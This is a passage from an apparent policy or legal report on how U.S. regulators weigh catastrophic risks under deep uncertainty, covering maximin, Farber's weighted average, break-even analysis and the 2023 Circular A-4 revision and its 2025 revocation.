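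### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle calls for action against serious threats before scientists are certain about them. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, says that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". A government could follow this version and still use cost-benefit analysis. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, also puts the burden of proof on those who propose an activity.

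American officials have been wary of the precautionary principle. John Graham, who headed OIRA under George W. Bush, said in 2002 that the government supported precautionary approaches but considered a universal precautionary principle mythical, "like a unicorn". Some statutes still require caution. The Clean Air Act, for example, calls for air-quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety".

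Sunstein (2003) argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that strong versions of the principle are "literally paralyzing". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. A ban on genetically modified crops might protect the environment but deprive poor people of cheap food. He thought the principle seemed useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than equal gains, assume nature is benign, and forget that a regulation can have harmful side effects.

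### Maximin

Maximin is a more precise form of precaution. An official using it compares the worst possible outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option leads either to winning $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to winning $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Someone following maximin would choose the second, as would most people who knew nothing about the odds.

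John Rawls, the political philosopher who made the rule famous, recommended it only for some decisions. He thought it worked best when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains beyond what the rule guarantees, and could face an unacceptable outcome under the other options. Gardiner used these conditions to defend precaution in environmental policy, and added that the threat must be realistic. He argued that climate change meets them, partly because the world economy can manage the cost of stabilizing emissions.

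Sunstein doubts that the condition about gains is often met. Very strict climate policies would raise energy prices and push some people into poverty, which no government should regard as a small loss. When the condition is met, he thinks the advice may be trivial, because anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe.

#### A drug with a possible hidden harm

Phillips-Robins tests maximin with the example of a new heart drug. Clinical trials show that the drug is safe, and approving it will probably save thousands of lives over ten years. Experts estimate a 1 in 100,000 chance that the trials missed a serious problem that would harm millions of people. Maximin requires the regulator to reject the drug.

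Suppose the drug would save 5,000 lives, and the hidden problem would kill 5 million people. That is a worse harm than the one Phillips-Robins describes, but the expected number of deaths is only 50, a hundredth of the lives saved. The expected deaths would equal the lives saved only if the chance of a hidden problem were 0.1%.

The example is a good reason not to use maximin for all regulation. It is a weaker objection to Gardiner's version, because the experts gave a probability and the drug's benefits are large. If the experts could not say whether the chance was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million, caution would be easier to defend, although thousands of people would still die without the drug.

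Phillips-Robins objects that limiting maximin to realistic threats reintroduces probabilities. A regulator might accept a 0.01% chance of a nuclear plant accident but not a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory. He argues that anyone who can set such thresholds might as well carry out a cost-benefit analysis. This goes too far, because checking a probability against a threshold takes less information than calculating an expected value. A regulator can sometimes be confident that a probability is above 1 in 10,000 without knowing whether it is 1% or 20%.

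#### Catastrophe on both sides

Maximin is least helpful when every option could lead to catastrophe. For example, research on new pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or might start one, and missile defenses might make a nuclear war less deadly or might provoke one.

Suppose that allowing the pathogen research could, at worst, lead to a laboratory leak that kills 50 million people. Banning it could, at worst, leave the world without a vaccine for a natural pandemic that kills 60 million. Maximin favors allowing the research, even if the leak is 1,000 times more likely than the natural pandemic. If scientists lowered their estimate of pandemic deaths to 40 million, maximin would favor a ban. The decision would depend entirely on guesses about the size of two remote disasters. If both worst cases were human extinction, maximin would rank the two policies equally.

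Maximin also works poorly for measures that make a disaster less likely without ruling it out. Suppose a $10 billion program would halve the chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people. The worst case with the program is a billion deaths and $10 billion spent, slightly worse than the worst case without it. A policymaker who applied maximin literally would therefore reject the program. Most of the pandemic measures that Shulman and Thornley propose are of this sort.

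Even if a government could eliminate worst cases, doing so might cost too much. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability and other serious hazards with up to a 90% chance of happening. Spending heavily to eliminate even one of the catastrophes might leave it no money to address the other hazards, including those almost certain to happen.

Scholars disagree similarly about artificial intelligence. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, uses maximin to argue for regulating AI now, but accepts that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers thought the lost benefits would probably outweigh the harms. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would avoid overregulation in the short term while strengthening the government's ability to respond later.

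### Sunstein's qualified defense

Sunstein gradually became more sympathetic to maximin. Two years after he called strong precaution paralyzing, he wrote in *Laws of Fear* that maximin was "an appealing decision rule whenever uncertainty is present", particularly when the possible outcomes were extremely bad. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argued that people sometimes underestimate the expected harm from catastrophes, and that politicians may delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later.

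Farber describes several versions of Sunstein's principle. Under the mildest, regulators should take account of even very unlikely catastrophes. Under a stronger one, they should adopt a margin of safety, like an insurance policy, whose size depends on its price. Both are compatible with cost-benefit analysis. Under the strongest, which Sunstein thought made sense only sometimes, regulators should identify the worst case and try to eliminate it.

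In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein also proposed a principle for irreversible harm, based on the theory of financial options, in which an investor pays for the right to decide later. A government might likewise pay to preserve a forest until it knows more about the forest's value. He warned that regulation can itself cause irreversible harm.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) still called the rule "a terrible idea" for most regulation but listed four situations in which it was attractive. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that eliminating it justifies the expense even at a low probability, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also favor eliminating it. The other two are fat tails and unknown probabilities. In *Averting Catastrophe*, published the following year, he argued that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the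 worst case is too terrible to risk.

In his 2024 article, Sunstein considers how much worse the worst case is than the other outcomes, and how much society would lose by avoiding it. In one example, allowing a new technology could bring anything from a gain of $2 billion a year to a loss of $10 million. Maximin would require a ban to avoid the possible loss. Sunstein would probably allow the technology, because the possible gain is so much larger. If the largest possible gain were $10 million and the largest possible loss were $2 billion, the same reasoning would support a ban.

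Sunstein describes this as a crude form of cost-benefit analysis that does not need probabilities. He maintains his original objection that eliminating one worst case can create other dangers or prevent enormous benefits. He offers no rule for cases where both the possible gain and the possible loss are huge, and he ends the article with what he calls a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

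### Weighing the best and worst cases

Farber considers maximin too blunt when precautions are expensive. He prefers a rule that takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. The weight on the worst case, written α (alpha), can be anything from 0 to 1:

Weighted harm = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

In Farber's example, one model predicts an expected harm of $1 billion from a decision, another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows how likely either model is to be right. Suppose a measure costing $6 billion would remove the harm completely. If the higher estimate gets weight α and there is no further adjustment for risk aversion, the weighted harm in billions of dollars is 1 + 9α, and the measure is worthwhile if this is more than 6.

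| Weight on the worst case | Weighted harm | Worth paying $6 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | No |
| 0.25 | $3.25 billion | No |
| 0.5 | $5.5 billion | No |
| 0.56 | $6.04 billion | Yes, barely |
| 0.75 | $7.75 billion | Yes |
| 1 | $10 billion | Yes |

The threshold is 5/9, or about 0.556. A weight of 1 gives the same answer as maximin, and a weight of 0 gives the same answer as maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome. Gersen and Vermeule think that these two rules are equally rational when the probabilities are unknown, and that the choice between them is arbitrary. The choice is still arbitrary under Farber's method, but officials must state how pessimistic they are, so legislators and journalists can challenge them.

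Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, suggests that officials should look to statutes for guidance when they are unsure how to treat uncertain harms. For example, the Clean Air Act's margin of safety would support giving the worst case a high weight. He has also proposed mentioning the method in the White House's guidance to agencies.

An older rule is to treat every possibility as equally likely when there is no reason to favor any of them. Under this rule, Farber's two models give an average harm of $5.5 billion, and the measure fails. If scientists publish a third model that also predicts $10 billion, the average rises to $7 billion and the measure passes. Farber's weighted average would not change, because the best and worst cases stay the same.

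The main weakness of Farber's method is that it depends heavily on which worst case analysts include. If the third model predicted $100 billion instead, the measure would pass with any weight above about 0.05. If the worst case were human extinction, which Posner values at $600 trillion, a weight of 1 in 120,000 would be enough. Farber recognizes that interest groups might exaggerate their scenarios, and he would consider only a worst case plausible enough to matter. But the method leaves the hardest part of the problem, deciding what is plausible, to officials' judgment.

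The weight is also different from a probability. Suppose that under one model, allowing some research would cost $10 billion and banning it would cost $1 billion, while under a second model the costs are reversed. Both options have the same best and worst cases, so Farber's method treats them as equal at any weight. But an official who thought the first model somewhat more likely would choose the ban.

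The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji developed a more elaborate method that uses such beliefs and adds an aversion to being wrong about them. Suppose an official gives each of Farber's models, with harms of $1 billion and $10 billion, an even chance and dislikes harm in proportion to its square. The average of 1² and 10² is 50.5, which is equivalent to a guaranteed harm of about $7.1 billion. The $6 billion measure then passes, although it would fail on the simple average of $5.5 billion. Farber notes that this method requires officials to put weights on the competing models, which may be impossible under deep uncertainty.

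### Robust plans and safe limits

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, a method for finding a plan that works reasonably well in many possible futures. Analysts choose candidate plans and test each one by computer under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They then look for the conditions in which the plans fail, revise the plans to deal with those weaknesses, and repeat the tests.

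Suppose a city can build a low sea wall, a high one, or one that it can raise later. The table gives the total cost of construction and flood damage in billions of dollars.

| Plan | Small sea-level rise | Medium rise | Large rise | Largest excess over the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 1 | 7 | 21 | 11 |
| High wall | 8 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Wall the city can raise | 2 | 6 | 11 | 1 |

Under maximin, the city would choose the high wall because it has the lowest worst-case cost, $10 billion. If the sea barely rises, that wall costs $7 billion more than necessary. The adjustable wall costs at most $1 billion more than the best choice, so the city can adopt it without knowing how far the sea will rise.

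Real problems do not always have such a convenient option. A plan that fails in 50 of 1,000 simulated futures is not necessarily safer than one that fails in 100, because analysts chose the futures and some may be far more likely than others. Running the simulations also takes time and expertise that many agencies lack. But officials can use the method to find which assumptions would cause a plan to fail, and then collect evidence about them.

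Safe minimum standards suit harms that begin suddenly beyond some threshold. A fish population may recover from moderate fishing but collapse if it falls below a certain size. If biologists do not know that size exactly, the government can require that the population stay well above their estimates, without calculating the expected value of each extra boat. Economists disagree about how strict such standards should be. Farber describes a softer version in which approaching the limit only triggers a closer study of costs and benefits.

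Knowing where a threshold lies can be very valuable. Farber cites an estimate that early knowledge of climate thresholds could be worth as much as 3% of the world's yearly output. For a danger such as an engineered pandemic, though, there may be nothing like a fish population to measure, and a government may not know how close it is to disaster.

### Break-even analysis

Analysts use break-even analysis to calculate how likely a disaster must be for a measure's expected benefits to equal its cost. The required probability is the measure's cost divided by the harm it would prevent if the disaster were otherwise certain. Agencies also use the method when they know the probability of a harm but not its money value. Circular A-4 recommends it under the name "threshold analysis".

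Suppose a $1 billion yearly program would halve the chance of a pandemic that costs the United States $16 trillion, the estimate for Covid-19 that Shulman and Thornley cite. The program breaks even if the yearly chance of such a pandemic is 1 in 8,000 without it, because halving that chance prevents $1 billion of expected harm. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the program would easily pass a cost-benefit test. If it reduced the chance by only 1%, the break-even chance would be 1 in 160, and the program would still pass, but by a much smaller margin.

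Break-even analysis can settle a decision even when experts disagree widely. The program that halves the risk of a new kind of pandemic breaks even at an annual chance of 1 in 8,000, so estimates ranging from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50 all support funding it. If the estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50, the analysis cannot settle the question, but it can still show officials that their disagreement matters only if some of them seriously believe the chance is below the break-even point. Phillips-Robins's argument that every decision implies a probability is most useful here, because officials can see the implied probability before they decide.

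Sunstein has strongly supported break-even analysis but accepts that it fails when experts cannot set useful limits on the probabilities or the harm. Farber doubts that agencies can set those limits reliably. He points out that officials failed to anticipate terrorists using passenger planes as weapons or a tsunami causing nuclear meltdowns. Groups whose members think alike tend to dismiss evidence that contradicts their views, and years without an accident can convince an agency that no accident will happen. Farber suggests surveying a wider group of experts.

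Farber also warns against asking only whether the harm will probably exceed the break-even point. Suppose a $6 billion measure would prevent a harm that has a 90% chance of being $1 billion and a 10% chance of being $100 billion. The harm will probably be far less than the measure's cost, but its expected value is $10.9 billion, so the measure is worthwhile.

Passing a break-even test does not show that a measure is the best one available. In 2012 the Justice Department issued standards to prevent prison rape after its proposed standards had easily passed a break-even analysis. Several commenters wanted stronger standards, but the department declined to adopt them. Farber finds its reasons dubious and thinks break-even analysis made it easier to treat the decision as a choice between the proposal and doing nothing.

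### The case for demoting or replacing cost-benefit analysis

Some critics object to cost-benefit analysis even when the probabilities are known. The economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling argued in *Priceless* (2004) that prices cannot express the value of human life, health and nature. Kysar argues that analysts cannot treat the discount rate as fixed for long-term policies, because the rate depends partly on those policies.

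The legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman, in *Putting Cost-Benefit Analysis in Its Place*, would limit the method to a narrower set of problems. She compares it to a company's choice of investments. A company can take prices and the rest of the economy as given, and so can an agency regulating one industry, but an analyst assessing a policy that might change the whole economy cannot.

Rose-Ackerman would require a cost-benefit analysis only when a rule corrects a market failure, affects a small part of the economy, and either has most of its effects within fifty years or is reversible. She would leave climate policy to political judgment, with economists helping find the cheapest way to reach the chosen goals. Her limits would exclude fewer catastrophic risks than her argument suggests. For example, a rule requiring safer biological laboratories could meet all her conditions, because it would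 cost little compared with the whole economy and reduce risk immediately.

In *Human Survival, Risk, and Law*, John William Draper (2016) proposes replacing cost-benefit analysis with two filters for significant risks to human survival. The first, a safety standard, would require reducing a risk until it was insignificant. Where that would restrict liberty too much, the second, a feasibility standard, would require reducing the risk as far as technology and the economy allowed. Draper thinks even a 0.1% yearly risk of global collapse would justify spending a great deal on prevention.

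Supporters of cost-benefit analysis have answered such criticisms. In *Retaking Rationality* (2008), Richard Revesz and Livermore argued that people who want stronger health and environmental protection should improve the method instead of rejecting it. In *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006), Matthew Adler and Eric Posner defended it as a practical way to improve people's overall well-being. They would correct for mistakes in the preferences it relies on. Draper cites them for the view that no workable alternative exists.

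Their defense of cost-benefit analysis is weakest when the probabilities are unknown, because an analysis based on invented numbers is a poor guide to anyone's well-being. But the proposed replacements have serious problems too. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner complained that nobody in the 1980s and 1990s had clearly explained the feasibility test. Draper replies that the legal scholar Gregory Keating did so in 2003. Rose-Ackerman also sees little merit in feasibility standards, because they ignore the balance of costs and benefits until a rule is about to cause widespread plant closures.

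In the chemical plant example, a feasibility standard would require a profitable industry to adopt Rule B, at $45 million a year, even if the expected loss from accidents were only $1 million a year. In a struggling industry that could not afford the rule, the same standard would allow a much greater danger to continue. Neither of Draper's filters would help a government with limited money decide how much to spend on preventing pandemics versus deflecting asteroids.

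## Rewriting the federal guidance on analysis

Agencies are unlikely to use any of these methods routinely unless OMB asks for them in Circular A-4. Joe Biden initiated the 2023 revision of the circular, since withdrawn, with a memorandum on his first day in office in January 2021. He asked for ways to modernize regulatory review and promote, among other values, "the interests of future generations".

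### The 2003 text

The 2003 circular deals briefly with outcomes whose probability nobody can estimate. An agency that presents scenarios instead of probabilities may add any information that helps show which scenario is most likely. The circular advises agencies to consider more research when the uncertainty could change the conclusion about net benefits, especially if a decision is irreversible or requires a large upfront investment.

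The circular acknowledges that later generations raise "special ethical considerations", because future citizens cannot take part in decisions that affect them. It suggests that agencies discount in the usual way and add a discussion of how the rule would affect those citizens.

Farber finds this guidance vague and out of date. He objects that the circular lacks advice on scenarios, recommends only qualitative judgment, and does not mention more rigorous techniques. He notes that discounting helps only when an agency can quantify future harm, which becomes harder the further ahead it looks. An agency could comply with the 2003 text by describing a catastrophe in one paragraph and then choosing a rule based only on the benefits it had quantified.

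### Farber's template

Farber argues that OMB could have used better wording even in 2003, because a federal regulation already contained some. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies write environmental impact statements for major projects. In 1986 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, changed its regulations on what these statements should say when information is missing. It removed a reference to "worst case analysis", according to the Department of Energy's *CEQ Notice of Final Rulemaking* (2018). Agencies instead had to disclose that information was missing and obtain it unless the cost was exorbitant. If they could not obtain it, they had to evaluate the possible harm from the evidence available. The regulation, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), covered impacts with "catastrophic consequences, even if their probability of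 occurrence is low".

Farber adapted this wording for Circular A-4 and published it on an environmental law blog, in Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022). An agency that could not estimate an outcome's likelihood with confidence would provide:

- a statement that it cannot do so
- a statement of why the outcome matters to the proposed rule
- a summary of the credible scientific evidence
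- its own evaluation of the outcome, using methods that scientists generally accept

Catastrophes would count even at a low probability, as long as the analysis was supported by credible evidence and "not based on pure conjecture". The agency would consult OMB about how to proceed. It would at least describe alternative scenarios and explain how it had chosen them and how it would assess the results. It could use tools such as Farber's weighted average of the best and worst cases, robust decision making and safe minimum standards. It would also follow any guidance in the statute, such as a required margin of safety.

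The environmental rule covers only adverse impacts, but Farber's version covers effects on a regulation's costs or benefits. An agency would therefore have to discuss a catastrophe that its rule might prevent, as well as one that the rule might cause.

The main advantage of the template is that agencies and courts already know its language. Many rules also need an environmental review, so the two documents would fit together more easily. But agencies can still do poor analysis under familiar language, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its statements. Officials would also have to decide whether expert forecasts of an unprecedented disaster are evidence or conjecture, and Farber's wording gives them little help.

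Legal Planet's *Confronting Uncertainty Under NEPA* (2009), an earlier set of recommendations for environmental impact statements, advised that an agency whose own project or rule might carry a catastrophic risk should at least have its analysis peer reviewed, and ideally commission an independent risk assessment. The 2022 template is less demanding on this point, requiring only consultation with OMB.

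### Phillips-Robins's amendment

In the same month as Farber's paper, Phillips-Robins proposed an amendment that would explicitly name catastrophic and existential risks. Agencies would quantify costs and benefits as far as possible, accounting for fat tails and uncertainty about important numbers. If the result depended heavily on a low probability of an enormous effect, they would also have to make a detailed case in words.

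He wanted to keep agencies from taking risky actions without considering a possible catastrophe, and to keep OIRA from rejecting useful precautions because nobody could justify them with precise numbers. The amendment therefore covers rules meant to reduce catastrophic risk and rules written for other reasons that might affect it. A rule to speed up approval of biotechnology products could fall into the second group.

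Farber and Phillips-Robins disagree about what an agency should do when it has no good estimate of a probability. Suppose the government considers requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Farber's template would let the agency state that it cannot estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic, then present scenarios and evidence. Phillips-Robins's amendment would have the agency estimate a range of probabilities anyway, calculate the net benefits, and explain how screening would stop an attacker. The amendment would give OIRA a number to compare with those for other rules, but officials might trust it more than they should.

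Phillips-Robins argues that having to give reasons improves decisions and makes them easier for Congress, outside experts and the public to challenge. He also considers cost-benefit analysis so entrenched that trying to replace it is "likely a fool's errand". But a required explanation could become a formality, as he thinks agencies' reports to OIRA on their plans already have.

Both texts would apply only to regulations. Circular A-4 does not cover other federal decisions that affect catastrophic risk, such as Phillips-Robins's examples of guidelines on funding for dangerous pathogen research and safety procedures for nuclear weapons.

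### The Legal Priorities Project's comments

In its draft revision, published in April 2023, OMB told agencies to study a period long enough to cover "all the important benefits and costs likely to result from regulation". In a footnote, OMB encouraged them to consider whether a rule involving catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations.

The Legal Priorities Project, now LawAI, welcomed the footnote but wanted OMB to make clear that "important" and "likely" effects include catastrophic threats of very low probability. The word "likely" could otherwise exclude most of them. If a rule on laboratory research created a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year, ten times the current threshold for an economically significant rule. But the pandemic would not be a likely effect of the rule. The group also cited a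 psychological study that found people underestimate the chance of bad events, especially events further in the future.

Its other main request was a minimum time frame, so that agencies would have to look at long-run effects even if they found those effects negligible. How much a minimum matters depends on the discount rate. If a rule permanently reduces a risk and brings the same benefit every year, an agency that stops counting after 20 years omits 55% of the present value at a 3% rate and 26% at 7%. If it stops after 50 years, it omits 23% at 3% but only about 3% at 7%.

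LawAI also asked for worked examples of how to choose between conflicting models, which the draft discussed mostly in a footnote. It wanted guidance on how to recognize an irreversible outcome and how to value keeping future options open. It also thought any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk should count as significant, whatever its annual effect on the economy. That would bring some minor rules under review, although OIRA would need a way to screen out far-fetched claims.

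### What the November 2023 revision changed

OMB received 4,498 comments, most of them from mass campaigns, and issued the final text seven months after the draft. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023) goes through the changes section by section.

The final circular gave more detailed instructions on the period an analysis should cover. Agencies were to begin their estimates in the year a rule would start to have effects, even if that was far in the future, and continue at least until they had captured all the costs and benefits that could affect the decision. This was close to what the Legal Priorities Project wanted, but it let each agency choose the number of years.

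The comparison reports no new guidance on catastrophic risk and does not mention the draft's footnote, so the subject seems to have received at most a footnote in a document of more than 90 pages. Farber's four statements are not among the changes either, although OMB did tell agencies to present important unquantified effects prominently.

#### Risk neutrality

The change that could have mattered most for catastrophes was to the general treatment of risk. The 2003 text assumes by default that agencies are risk neutral, so they treat a 1% chance of losing $1 billion as equal to a certain loss of $10 million. The 2023 text replaced this default with risk aversion. It showed agencies how to calculate a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that people would value as much as an uncertain one. It used 1.4 for η, the same measure that appears in the Ramsey formula.

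The table applies that value to three risks with the same expected loss.

| Chance of the loss | Share of income lost | Expected loss | Share of income people would give up to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 1 in 110 | 99% | 0.9% | 11.1% |

Risk aversion makes almost no difference to the value of preventing the moderate loss, but it makes preventing the worst one worth about 12 times its expected value. The method fails if people could lose everything, for the reason Weitzman described. It suits losses of income better than deaths, which agencies value at a fixed amount each.

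#### Effects abroad

The 2023 text allowed agencies to count effects on foreigners in their main analysis in some cases. The draft's examples included cases where counting global effects might persuade other countries to adopt similar rules. For catastrophes, this could greatly increase the benefits counted, since Americans are less than 4% of the people Shulman and Thornley's package would be expected to save.

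Business groups objected that other governments would often leave the United States to bear the cost. In its published response, OMB declined to say which reaction was more common and told agencies to judge each case on the evidence. Some commenters wanted a global analysis for every rule, but only as a supplement. OMB rejected both parts, reasoning that a global analysis would not be worth the effort when a rule had trivial effects abroad, and that effects on foreigners sometimes belonged in the main estimate. It listed the Legal Priorities Project among the supporters of counting global effects for problems that cross borders.

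### The peer review

A contractor also chose nine outside experts, most of them economists, to review the draft. OMB's response opens with praise from five of them. One of the nine, Glenn Blomquist of the University of Kentucky, later concluded in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) that the reviewers largely agreed on three objections and that OMB ignored them. Most preferred a discount rate of about 3%. Most also wanted the main estimate to exclude distributional weights, which count a dollar as worth more to a poorer person, and to focus on benefits to Americans.

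"Ignored" is a little strong, since OMB raised its proposed discount rate from 1.7% to 2%, the figure reviewers Kenneth Gillingham and W. Kip Viscusi had each suggested, though Viscusi also wanted results at 3%. Gillingham supported global estimates where agencies could not reliably separate the domestic effects. Blomquist selected the quotations and had opposed OMB on all three points, but they show wide unease about what belonged in the main estimate.

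The reviewers were also cautious about risk aversion. William Pizer thought risk neutrality was still a reasonable choice for most analyses. Gillingham would have allowed certainty equivalents, but usually only in a secondary analysis. Christina Romer warned that they would be hard to calculate and could lead agencies to substantially understate the importance of risk. She preferred a standard adjustment to the discount rate.

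Viscusi was surprised that the draft referred to "non-expected utility frameworks", a category that includes maximin and Farber's weighted average. He wanted agencies to use the average estimate of a risk instead of its upper bound. That advice is compatible with Phillips-Robins's amendment, because a properly calculated average includes the tail of the distribution, but it would give agencies little scope to use Farber's tools.

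None of the comments that Blomquist quotes is about catastrophic risk.

### The revocation

The 2023 circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 1, 2025. Trump ordered its revocation on January 31, 2025, in Executive Order 14192, and OMB reinstated the 2003 text in February. Proposed rules had been subject to the 2023 text for about eleven months and most final rules for about one, so few rules can have gone from proposal to final publication under it. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi writes that the revision was in place for little more than two months, which matches neither period.

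On the same day in November 2023, OMB had also revised Circular A-94, which covers federal spending programs, for the first time since 1992. Vought reversed that revision with immediate effect on April 8, 2025, in a one-paragraph memorandum that gave no reasons. He kept only an appendix from January 2025 that agencies use for cost-effectiveness and leasing decisions.

OMB does not appear to have proposed or issued another version of Circular A-4 in 2026. In February 2026 Cordes was still arguing that advances in scholarship justified a revision.

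### How long reform by guidance lasts

The 2003 text had lasted more than twenty years under presidents of both parties, and Viscusi attributes that durability to its neutral approach. He argues that the 2023 changes mostly made it easier for regulations to pass a cost-benefit test, and that any Republican administration would probably have revoked them. Business groups had given a similar warning during the comment period, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) and its allies asked OMB to withdraw the draft and make only technical updates that had wide bipartisan support.

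On this account, the provisions most useful for catastrophic risk were revoked along with more contentious ones on discounting and distribution. A short amendment on catastrophic risk alone might have been more likely to survive. Farber's template, for example, could count against either a new regulation or a repeal if it created a serious danger. But an administration that encourages agencies to justify repeals without economic analysis may not want even a neutral requirement to discuss remote harms.

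Under the restored 2003 circular, an agency can still present catastrophic scenarios, calculate a break-even probability and explain its reasoning in words, but it has little reason to do the extra work. *Guidance Is Not Enough*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis*, argues that most commenters concentrated on the circular's wording and paid too little attention to the work needed to put it into practice. Agencies can also change their practice while the guidance stays the same, as the EPA did in January 2026 when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air.

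Requirements for analysis are harder to remove when they are written into a regulation, but an agency can still repeal them. The Department of Transportation had such rules in Trump's first term, repealed them under Biden, and proposed restoring them in May 2025. It issued the final version in April 2026, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement, Rulemaking* (2026). The department must now provide a cost-benefit analysis for each rule or explain why the expected impact or the need for safety makes one unnecessary. Restoring these requirements took almost a year and a round of public comment, whereas Vought replaced Circular A-94 in a day.

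## Why regulatory review rarely reaches a failure to act

Rewording Circular A-4 can improve only the analyses that agencies write. If no agency proposes a rule on synthetic DNA, nobody has to analyze the danger, whatever the circular recommends. Livermore builds his case for procedural reform on this point. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Regulatory review begins only when an agency proposes something.
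2. Agencies decide what to propose mainly on legal and political grounds, with little regard to costs and benefits.
3. Government makes catastrophic risks worse mostly by failing to act, not by acting unwisely.
4. Better methods of analysis alone would therefore leave the main failure untouched.

The argument also assumes that agencies fail to propose some worthwhile rules. If they proposed all of them, a review that only stopped bad proposals would be enough.

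### Review waits for a proposal

In the chemical plant example, OIRA could compare Rule A with Rule B because an agency had put both forward. If the agency had done nothing, the country would have lost Rule A's net benefit of $5 million a year, and no official would have had to calculate the loss.

The legal scholars Bagley and Revesz (2006) called OIRA's review "almost wholly reactive", and OMB had also called it "reactive" in a 2002 report to Congress. Their examples of inaction come from the EPA. The Clean Air Act told the agency to keep a list of hazardous air pollutants and limit emissions of each. The EPA added only seven in two decades, so in 1990 Congress listed 189 itself and set deadlines. Twelve years after the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974, the EPA had set limits for only 23 contaminants. OIRA could review only the limits that the EPA proposed, so its review did not cover substances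 for which the EPA had proposed none.

OIRA has also tended to weaken the rules that do arrive. In 2003 Congress's auditors identified 17 rules that had changed significantly during a year of OIRA reviews, 14 of them from the EPA. The reviews removed or delayed requirements in six of the EPA's rules, moved four toward cheaper alternatives, and sent three back for new cost calculations. None became stricter. Bagley and Revesz call the process a "one-way ratchet", because OIRA objects when a rule costs too much but not when a stricter rule would bring greater net benefits.

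Presidents can direct agencies' attention. Trump's ten-for-one order has agencies looking for rules to repeal, and earlier heads of OIRA sometimes urged agencies to start new rules. Livermore partly models his proposed Catastrophic Risk Review on that earlier practice. Both are exceptions to the first premise, but neither made anyone responsible for finding catastrophic dangers that no rule covers.

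### How agencies choose what to work on

Agenda setting is an agency's choice of which problems to work on, made before it drafts any regulation. Livermore describes many influences on this choice. Congress writes the statutes, controls budgets and holds hearings. Presidents appoint loyalists to senior posts and move decisions into the White House. Judges demand detailed records, which take up staff time that could go to other rules. Companies and advocacy groups petition, lobby and sue. An accident in the news can displace longer-term plans, and after an election the staff may have to start undoing several years of their own work.

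Livermore finds no formal use of cost-benefit criteria in this process. A judge can strike down a rule because its analysis is poor, but not because the agency should have been working on something more valuable. Clinton's order requires annual planning, but Phillips-Robins thinks this requirement has little practical effect.

NASA's search for asteroids is a counterexample. In 1998 the agency set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer across. In 2003 a team of scientists working for NASA studied whether to look for smaller ones. They estimated how much harm different ground and space telescopes could help avert, compared that with what each system would cost, and recommended finding 90% of hazardous objects at least 140 meters across, for roughly $240 million to $400 million. Two years later Congress passed a law giving NASA a similar goal, with a deadline of 2020.

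In this case a cost-benefit analysis came before the decision to act and helped set a public agenda. OIRA's regulatory review played no part, because a telescope program is not a regulation. The analysis influenced the goal more than the budget, and NASA missed the deadline with fewer than half of the asteroids found. NASA has since tested a way to deflect asteroids in the DART mission, which Murphy's Jotwell review mentions. The spacecraft hit the asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022 and altered its orbit.

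In the asteroid search, one agency was clearly responsible and astronomers could estimate the odds from past impacts, so the case cannot show whether procedure or method matters more. A better test would be a risk whose odds are well known but for which no agency is clearly responsible, and natural pandemics come close to that.

### Whether agencies do too much or too little

A long tradition in economics and law holds that agencies regulate too much. Livermore calls this the overactivity hypothesis. If it is right, review should concentrate on stopping rules. Suppose ten rules are possible in some field and six have benefits greater than their costs. An overactive agency proposes all ten, OIRA rejects the other four, and the six take effect. If a passive agency proposes only three of the six, OIRA approves those and never sees the other three.

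The economist William Niskanen gave a well-known reason to expect agencies to do too much. He argued that agency heads seek larger budgets and wider mandates because these bring higher pay and prestige. Public choice theorists, who apply economists' assumption of self-interest to politics, add that established companies may welcome regulations that keep competitors out. Officials may also care so much about their agency's mission that they neglect the cost to everyone else.

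Livermore thinks each of these claims is sometimes true but none is true in general. Unlike company executives, who might earn more when profits rise, agency heads do not earn more when their budgets grow, and expansion brings hostile hearings. Some people join the government for the pay and benefits, and some of Trump's first-term appointees seemed to want their agencies to shrink. Companies that would like a rule that burdens their competitors may prefer no rule at all.

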